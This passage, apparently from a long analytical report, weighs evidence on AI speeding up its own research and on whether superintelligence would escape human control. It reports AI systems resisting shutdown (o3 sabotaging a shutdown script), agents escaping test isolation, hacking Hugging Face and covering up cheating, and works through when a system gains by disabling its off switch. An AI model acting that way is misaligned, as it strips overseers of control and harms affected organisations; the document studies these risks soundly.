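Their formula can also produce Naam's result, with a smaller estimate of how much AI has helped. Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn that AI raises research output by less than it raises each researcher's output, because labour is only one of the inputs. If labour's weight is one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, quadrupling labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is about 3 per cent per ECI point, a fifth of what the loop requires. If research effort rose by only 30 per cent, the rate is less than a ninth of what the loop requires. Naam's whole range therefore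 corresponds to research effort rising to between about 1.3 and 1.6 times its early 2025 level, which is not an extreme estimate.

According to Smith's summary in Noahpinion, Naam also argues that each increase in AI capability brings a smaller speed-up than the one before, that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money, and that AI progress shows no sign yet of accelerating. The last argument was reasonable in September, when outsiders could see only the models that companies had released.

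### Surveys, code and controlled trials

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR randomly decided, for each task, whether experienced programmers could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

METR (2026) later repeated the trial with newer tools. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits, but both margins of error include zero. The trial had also become hard to run, because some programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than the trial measured.

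In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. Value may have risen less than speed because people use AI to do more of the tasks it makes easy, including some they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

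Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, though some of his colleagues disagree. A simple formula shows how he could be right even if most research isn't coding. If coding has a weight of one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the research. But Kwa has to assume that a line of code written with AI is worth as much as a line from 2021–2024. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done, and the same formula gives 1.6 times the research.

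These gains in labour would produce much smaller gains in a company's research as a whole. The table uses two formulas for research effort from the discussion of bottlenecks. In one, labour has a weight of one third and can replace computing power fairly well. In the other, labour and computing power have equal weights and replace each other poorly (σ = 0.5).

| Gain in research labour | Effort, labour weight one third (σ = 1) | Effort, equal weights (σ = 0.5) |
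|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 50 times | 3.7 times | 2.0 times |

Employees who say they are 12 times as productive could therefore be right even if their company's research is going only about twice as fast.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR found roughly the same pace when Anthropic gave it access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. Its researchers studied the data and conducted about 15 interviews from mid-August to late October 2026, then published their findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report at length. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR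 judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

This result is more impressive because nearly all of METR's baseline comes after a clear acceleration in 2024, which Epoch AI found and attributed to reasoning models. Anthropic's pace has thus roughly doubled on top of that earlier rise.

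METR is confident that the computing power used for training didn't start growing faster, and it guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". Anthropic is progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before. On METR's guess, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80 per cent is the report's weakest number. METR says it is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

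The 1.9 figure is better supported, but it also has problems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period. METR treats the employees' twelvefold estimates as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort. METR (2026) was equally strict in May, when it criticised Anthropic's February risk report for using a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions to argue that the risk was low.

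Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of the findings.

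Even so, METR's report is the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because outsiders with access to internal data reached a conclusion that many of them hadn't expected. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The report doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. Anthropic's training runs kept growing at their usual rate throughout. METR had data on what Anthropic spent running AI agents, but the public doesn't know how much more computing power went into the agents or into experiments. A one-off shift of computers from other work to AI assistants could double the pace but not increase it further. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its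 view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's published estimates had been lower than METR's and had not shown a sustained doubling of pace. thezvi reports that the company put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and later at about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's number is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. KSL reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

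The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy names a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research as a threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

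The projected dates depend on which curve is fitted to the two figures. A straight line through 1 and 26 per cent reaches 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. An S-curve through the same figures passes 50 per cent in October 2026 and 90 per cent in February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining research is the hardest to hand over to AI. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

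Results on tests of particular research skills are similarly uneven. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but fail most problems that involve complicated debugging.

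OpenAI's data come from its own research tasks, so they are more relevant than a benchmark. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam reads OpenAI's results on its research tasks as flat, and Noahpinion cites Theo Jaffee's observation that AI hasn't fully automated even the smaller research tasks.

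These results are consistent with Anthropic's doubled pace. If a model does the first seven hours of an eight-hour task and a person has to finish it, the researcher has saved most of a day, but the task still counts as one that AI couldn't complete alone. Naam is right that such a system can't run the loop by itself, but it can still speed up the people who do.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

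Patel thinks full automation will come quickly once it starts, because AI research resembles mathematics. In the passage quoted in Noahpinion, he says that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that one has now, by OpenAI's account, solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He says AI went from worse than most people to better than the best in every field where it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. AI research offers the same kind of practice, since a company can measure whether a change improved a model.

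He then estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much per week as a human one, because today's models already work about ten times as fast as people and could work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. They would use some of that time to build tens of thousands of times more training environments, the automatically marked practice problems that models now learn from.

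The fiftyfold figure covers only labour. As the table shows, that increase would raise research effort 3.7-fold under one formula and about twofold under the other, unless better researchers also learn to get more from each experiment. The comparison with mathematics works best for improvements that are cheap to test, because large experiments are expensive.

Some evidence suggests that the easy gains run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues compare automated research to picking apples, where agents soon clear the low branches and then slow down. Agents also struggle to judge which results are worthwhile. When Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions in 2026, the agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both answers.

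Patel's argument about training environments is stronger. Some researchers argue that most progress in algorithms has been progress in data. If they are right, a machine that can produce good practice problems in bulk removes one of the main limits on the next model. But most of those problems would be ones whose answers a computer can check, so progress would speed up first on a narrow range of tasks.

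### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to interviews held in 2025, and 25 agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described the same route to it, in which models first become very good at programming, then at AI research.

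After that point they disagreed. Researchers at the leading companies found an intelligence explosion more credible than academics did. The company researchers know more about what the newest systems can do, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on rapid progress. People who expect such progress are also more likely to take these jobs.

We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, and six out of seven people they invited didn't take part. The interviews are also more than a year old. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The prediction that companies would keep such models to themselves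 has held up well, since METR's findings in 2026 were based on three internal models that Anthropic had not released.

More senior figures have since put their names to similar views. The September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues had more than 20 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It reports tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take several months. The author list shows that the idea is now well within the field's mainstream, but it adds little evidence because the extrapolations rest on the same trends that everyone else is using.

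### AI 2027 and other fast forecasts

The most detailed forecast of a fast route to superintelligence is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company first builds AI that helps its programmers. By March 2027 the AI is better at programming than any person, within months it is better at AI research too, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. Each system speeds up work on the next one. Algorithms improve at 1.5 times the normal pace in early 2026, 2 times by the end of that year, 3 times in January 2027, 4 times in March and 50 times by September.

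In early 2026 the scenario's authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace from the date of publication, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028, a year later than in the scenario.

thezvi argues that METR's report puts reality several months ahead of the scenario again. This is hard to judge, because METR measured all of Anthropic's progress and the scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithms. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from algorithms and half from more computing power. If AI added 0.7 to the total pace, and all of it through better algorithms, then algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast as they would have done. The scenario reaches that level at about the end of 2026, so it is roughly on schedule. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation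 gives 1.5 and 4.2 times, which the scenario reaches in early 2026 and March 2027.

The early part of the scenario is on schedule, but that is little evidence that the rest will be. So far AI has sped up research mostly by assisting people. In the scenario, the speed-up rises from fourfold to fiftyfold in six months because AI acquires good research judgement and then takes over the research. Nobody has yet observed either step.

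Other forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Neither would guarantee an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers could still face diminishing returns. In August 2025, METR asked a panel about the acceleration itself, and Cunningham and colleagues report the results. The typical expert gave a 20 per cent chance that by 2029 *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent.

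Those numbers now look too low. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, ECI points are proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, so if a company's scores rise 1.9 times as fast as before, its effective compute also grows 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic seems to be almost halfway from the old rate to the tripled one, with more than two years left. But it is one company, and its recent record may be better than its rivals'.

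### If progress only stays steady

Smith doubts that the answer matters as much as both sides think. He expects steady progress to make AI superhuman in most domains before long. He writes in Noahpinion that in three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion.

METR's time horizon illustrates what "steady" means here. If it keeps growing about eightfold a year from the 16 hours of spring 2026, it will reach about 1,000 hours in spring 2028 and 8,000 hours, or four years of a person's full-time work, in spring 2029. If the whole industry moved at twice that pace, as Anthropic seems to be doing, it would reach 8,000 hours in autumn 2027. That is 18 months sooner, which matters to anyone trying to prepare but is small compared with the change itself.

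The calculation assumes that tasks lasting years are like tasks lasting hours, only longer, and it covers software, where progress has been fastest. Smith's "most domains" includes robotics and other physical work, for which there is no comparable record. He also expects the economic effects to come in jumps even if capabilities rise smoothly. Factories adopted electricity quickly once it became worthwhile, and then most of the gain was over. AI could pass such a threshold in one industry after another, causing a small explosion of growth in each.

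Smith also leaves out that companies can't keep tripling their computing power for many more years. Their revenue has helped pay for this so far. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If that growth slows before AI becomes superhuman in most fields, AI will have to do more of the research just to keep progress at its present rate.

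## Whether greater intelligence means escape from human control

The sixth step of the runaway argument is that the superintelligence escapes our control. This doesn't follow even if AI research speeds itself up until it produces one. A system is out of control only if it does something the people responsible for it don't want and can't stop. Fast growth might make both conditions more likely, for the reasons Ord gives, but a machine could become superintelligent overnight and still follow every instruction.

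### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human brains combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals and collect resources because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. AI has a different origin, and Pinker knows of no law that turns intelligent systems into megalomaniacs.

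Pinker's opponents agree with much of this. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might therefore have no desire to dominate people and still not care about them. In the grimmer ending of AI 2027, which Pinker quotes in his November article, the AI kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels. Readers in the forum thread *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* complained that Pinker was still attacking the idea of an "alpha-male lust for domination" and had missed the argument that power is useful for almost any purpose.

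Pinker also rejects stories in which an AI takes an instruction too literally, such as the one where a machine told to make paperclips makes them out of our bodies. He calls these stories self-refuting, because a machine brilliant enough to do this would also understand what we meant. But his own distinction between intelligence and motivation weakens this reply. A student may understand that her teacher wants her to learn the subject and still memorise only what will be in the exam. An AI could likewise know what its developers intended and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded.

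Pinker's argument from safety engineering is better. Engineers test machines before relying on them, and in rich countries the rates of fatal accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. Few companies would give an untested machine control of the physical world. But engineers learned much of what they know from accidents that society survived. Pinker also admitted in September 2026, according to IT之家, that he had not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He takes the danger of AI agents without proper constraints seriously, and wants independent oversight, clear responsibility and human control.

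### Why most goals might favour power

The usual answer to Pinker is that an AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. An AI can't cure a disease or make paperclips after people switch it off, so either goal gives it a reason to stay on. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later called it *instrumental convergence*. Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, lists the intermediate goals the argument predicts: staying switched on, keeping one's objectives unchanged, gaining resources and becoming more capable.

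Suppose there is a probability *q* that people will switch a system off before it finishes its task. The system finishes with probability 1 − *q* if it leaves the switch alone, and with probability 1 − *d* if it disables the switch, where *d* is the chance that somebody catches it. Ignoring the effort involved, a system whose only goal is to finish does better by disabling the switch whenever *d* is less than *q*. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off, for example, it gains from disabling the switch when its chance of being caught is 5 per cent, and loses when that chance is 30 per cent. A more intelligent system may be harder to catch, and so more likely to gain from disabling the switch.

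Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a more general argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goals assign each outcome a random value, then nine times out of ten the best outcome requires staying on. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of nine, this would be true 99 times out of 100. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds in many environments where one choice keeps more options open than another.

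All of this needs several premises:

- The system chooses actions by their expected consequences, and cares about consequences far enough ahead for shutdown or extra resources to matter.
- It understands that people might switch it off, and it can do something about it.
- The expected gain is greater than the cost, including the risk of getting caught.
- Its goals don't include deferring to people, or don't give this enough weight.

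The second premise doesn't hold for the chess program Stockfish. Being switched off mid-game would stop it from winning, but it never resists, because it evaluates only moves on the board. Clark questions the first premise. He doubts that an agent must always optimise, and prefers Kant's view that some principles hold whatever the consequences. Engineers could try to build a system that won't deceive its operators even when deception would help with its task, though nobody knows how to guarantee this.

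Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) how a system might even benefit from deferring to its user. Suppose its only goal is to satisfy the user's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the user and a 40 per cent chance of losing the user 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average. Letting the user block the action if it is bad is worth 6, so the system has a reason to keep its off switch.

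This reason gets weaker as the system becomes more confident. In this example, the system does better by ignoring the user if the user makes the wrong decision more than 40 per cent of the time. If the system is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. So a superintelligence that was nearly always right about our wishes, or merely confident that it was, would have little reason to wait for our decision.

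A more basic weakness in Turner's argument is that it treats goals as random. Averaging over every conceivable goal is a poor way to learn about the goals that developers actually produce, and the no-free-lunch theorem has a similar problem. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that the case is modest even if goals are random. Rational agents with random desires would lean towards preserving their desires, leaving less to chance, and keeping more choices open for later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or to preserve themselves, and concluded that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

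Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that the idea is defined too vaguely to yield real predictions, and that on the most charitable reading it predicts AI behaviour badly. The first complaint is often fair, because "almost any goal" and "resources" can mean nearly anything. But "incoherent" is too strong, since the calculation about the off switch makes sense and its conclusion follows from its premises. It remains unclear whether real systems satisfy those premises.

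Experiments on whether AI systems resist shutdown have had mixed results. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that this behaviour disappeared when they told the model clearly that shutdown took priority. They concluded that the model was confused about its instructions and wasn't trying to preserve itself. Palisade then tested more models and found that some still interfered at times, even when explicitly told not to. These results show that a system can resist shutdown, but a general drive to survive would not depend so strongly on the wording of the instructions.

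### Does the argument change the meaning of intelligence?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they say that the claim about growth to superintelligence requires *general intelligence*, the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. A machine with general intelligence could ask whether paperclips are worth destroying a planet for. A machine with only instrumental intelligence couldn't, but Müller and Cannon see no reason to think it would become superintelligent. If they are right, the argument makes the same mistake as "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark", where "light" changes meaning.

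The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in the same year that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. A machine that is good enough at finding means can also think about goals, including its own, but it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. In Yudkowsky's example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi can imagine enjoying murder afterwards, but he refuses because murder conflicts with his present values. For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser could refuse a pill that would make it kind.

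Häggström's reply largely succeeds. Good research requires people to revise their goals, but mostly intermediate ones. A cancer researcher who abandons a useless drug doesn't need to ask whether cancer is worth curing. An AI could likewise revise its intermediate goals while improving AI, without ever questioning its final goal. So the runaway argument can use "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at achieving goals in a wide range of fields, including AI research.

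Müller and Cannon could still answer that a sufficiently rational being would recognise some goals as wrong and give them up. Some philosophers think that reason alone can move us to act morally. But people often do what they know is wrong, and it would be risky to assume that machines are different.

Müller and Cannon's paper is more useful as a reminder of how little the orthogonality thesis establishes. The thesis is that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, not that it probably will. Language models learn from human writing and can discuss ethics fluently, but whether they also act ethically depends on their training, and we can find out only by studying them. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

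### Tools with borrowed goals

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, denies in Persuasion that AI systems have aims of their own or will spontaneously develop goals independent of human direction. He told Mounk that they are "very general tools" and that he would object whenever anyone described them as having intentions. He accepts that they can do a lot of damage, as other products can, and wants companies to test and control them properly.

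Kaplan also argues that the frightening stories become much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". An AI that could design a deadly virus could also help to design a vaccine against it. This is a good reason not to ignore the benefits of AI, but it doesn't make harm unlikely, because the same technology can do both. The two versions of the story also differ if instrumental convergence holds, because an AI with almost any goal might find it useful to take resources from us, but only an AI with particular goals would find it useful to save us.

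An AI also doesn't need final goals of its own to do something nobody asked for. People give an AI agent a goal, such as fixing a program, and the agent chooses the intermediate steps. Someone who tells an overzealous assistant to get a document "whatever it takes" has supplied the goal, but may still be horrified if the assistant commits a burglary to get it. Companies are deliberately making AI more capable of such independent work, and Alexander says the models that are best at other things also tend to be best at agency and planning.

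The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that whether a machine wants anything matters for predicting its behaviour. It criticises Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for dismissing whether Stockfish "wants" to win as a question of definition. They are right about chess, because you can predict that Stockfish will defend its king without settling what wanting is. But those predictions work because we know what Stockfish computes and which moves it considers. Nobody knows this much about a large language model, so describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal may lead to bad predictions in unfamiliar situations. Kaplan's warning about human-like language applies here, though it doesn't show that the model's behaviour will be safe.

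### Withholding power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to adopt AI slowly, accept that AI may become very capable but deny that capability is what we should worry about. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish intelligence from *power*, the ability to change one's surroundings. People gained most of their power through technology and institutions, not better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to limit the power people give AI. A company could let an AI read its accounts but not make payments, require a person to approve large decisions, and have the system shut off automatically if it behaves strangely.

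Pinker made a similar point in 2019. He wrote that without human cooperation even a superintelligence would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors and supply its electricity. He also advised against building a malevolent computer that controls everything and can't be switched off.

Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Stalin had enormous power, while Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together. But Britain had many inventors like Trevithick, who together helped it build an empire. So Patel expects automated companies to outcompete human ones in ordinary ways, rather than a single AI to outwit everybody.

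But the owners of those companies might give power away. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own views, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the money. If human managers only slow it down, they have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happened in enough companies, people could lose control of the economy without any machine rebelling or breaking a rule. Vinge foresaw this pressure in 1993, arguing that competition would favour machines without strict rules.

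Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI is bad for business, and that governments can strengthen this incentive. They point to the self-driving car company Waymo, whose safety record helped it outlast less careful rivals. The incentive works when failures are visible, traceable by customers or regulators to whoever caused them, and small enough for society to recover. It works less well if AI makes a company richer for years before anyone notices a danger. So people can withhold power from a very intelligent machine, but they give up more by doing so when the machine is more useful.

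### A proof about containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, is the source of some people's belief that mathematicians have proved we couldn't contain a superintelligence. Its proof concerns an imaginary checker that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly decides whether running the program would harm people.

No such checker can exist. For any harmless calculation, we can write a new program that performs the calculation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when the calculation finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given calculation finishes. This is the *halting problem*, and Turing's work in 1936 showed that no program can solve it in every case.

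The proof is valid, but it rules out only a general procedure that is right about every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check, and one that prints today's date and then stops is easy to verify. A checker could also label each program "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" and block all but the safe ones. It would block some harmless programs, but it would never let a harmful one through. The halting problem also disappears if programs run for a limited time, such as an hour, because the computer then stops any that haven't finished.

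The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, so the same result applies to laptops, yet nobody concludes that we can't control them. People usually contain a computer by restricting what it is connected to, without first predicting everything it might do.

In practice, a checker cautious enough to be reliable would block every leading AI model, because no one can write down a complete mathematical definition of harm, and no one has proved that a large language model will never cause it. Developers instead rely on tests, monitoring and isolation from the outside world, which can work but don't prove that a model is safe.

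### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, some of the agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the agents also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company didn't notice any of this until Hugging Face told it. In 2019, Pinker had thought it obvious that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". These agents didn't take over the lab either, but his statement now needs qualification.

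Kaplan told Mounk that this was not a breakout. OpenAI had deliberately disabled the models' safety controls for the test, which he considers reasonable, but had put them in a badly designed environment. He blames "incompetence and negligence". He also thinks talk of a thousand cooperating agents is misleading, since they were copies of one program that a company had started in parallel. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) similarly attributes the year's incidents mostly to poor oversight and engineering, which standard security practices can improve.

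They are probably right about the cause, but the incident is still relevant to the sixth step, because control consists largely of oversight and engineering and is poor when they are. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But it notes that they violated instructions and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

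The agents' behaviour can be explained without a desire for power. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* cites the journalist Fareed Zakaria's point that OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful. Those are good qualities in a worker, but they also helped the agents pursue their task in ways nobody had authorised. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. This fits the idea that a system may seek access as a means to an ordinary goal. It is weak support for the broader claim about most goals, because developers had trained these systems to solve this kind of problem. Arepo also objects to using the attack as an example of instrumental convergence.

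The incident also bears on Marcus's claim that we can simply shut AI off. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July. It then moved to contain them, and the off switch worked. A system that could do irreversible damage within a week would have had time to do it before OpenAI responded.

Common Dreams says that Anthropic and Google have also reported hacking incidents involving AI. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. Like the attack on Hugging Face, these failures of control required neither superintelligence nor explosive growth.

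More incidents wouldn't necessarily mean that models were getting harder to control. Suppose that agents perform 10 million tasks in a year and exceed their authority in one out of every 100,000, causing 100 incidents. If they perform a hundred times as many tasks the next year, incidents rise to 1,000 even if the failure rate falls by 90%. The Korea Times cites independent evaluations in which newer models often did better on safety tests than older ones. But a more capable agent can do more damage when it fails, so a falling failure rate isn't enough to show that the total risk is falling.

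The incidents also don't show that growing intelligence makes loss of control inevitable. Companies can test new models more thoroughly, give them fewer permissions and delay their release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. People still controlled that decision, but they knew about the problem only because the model misbehaved where they could see it. A more capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.
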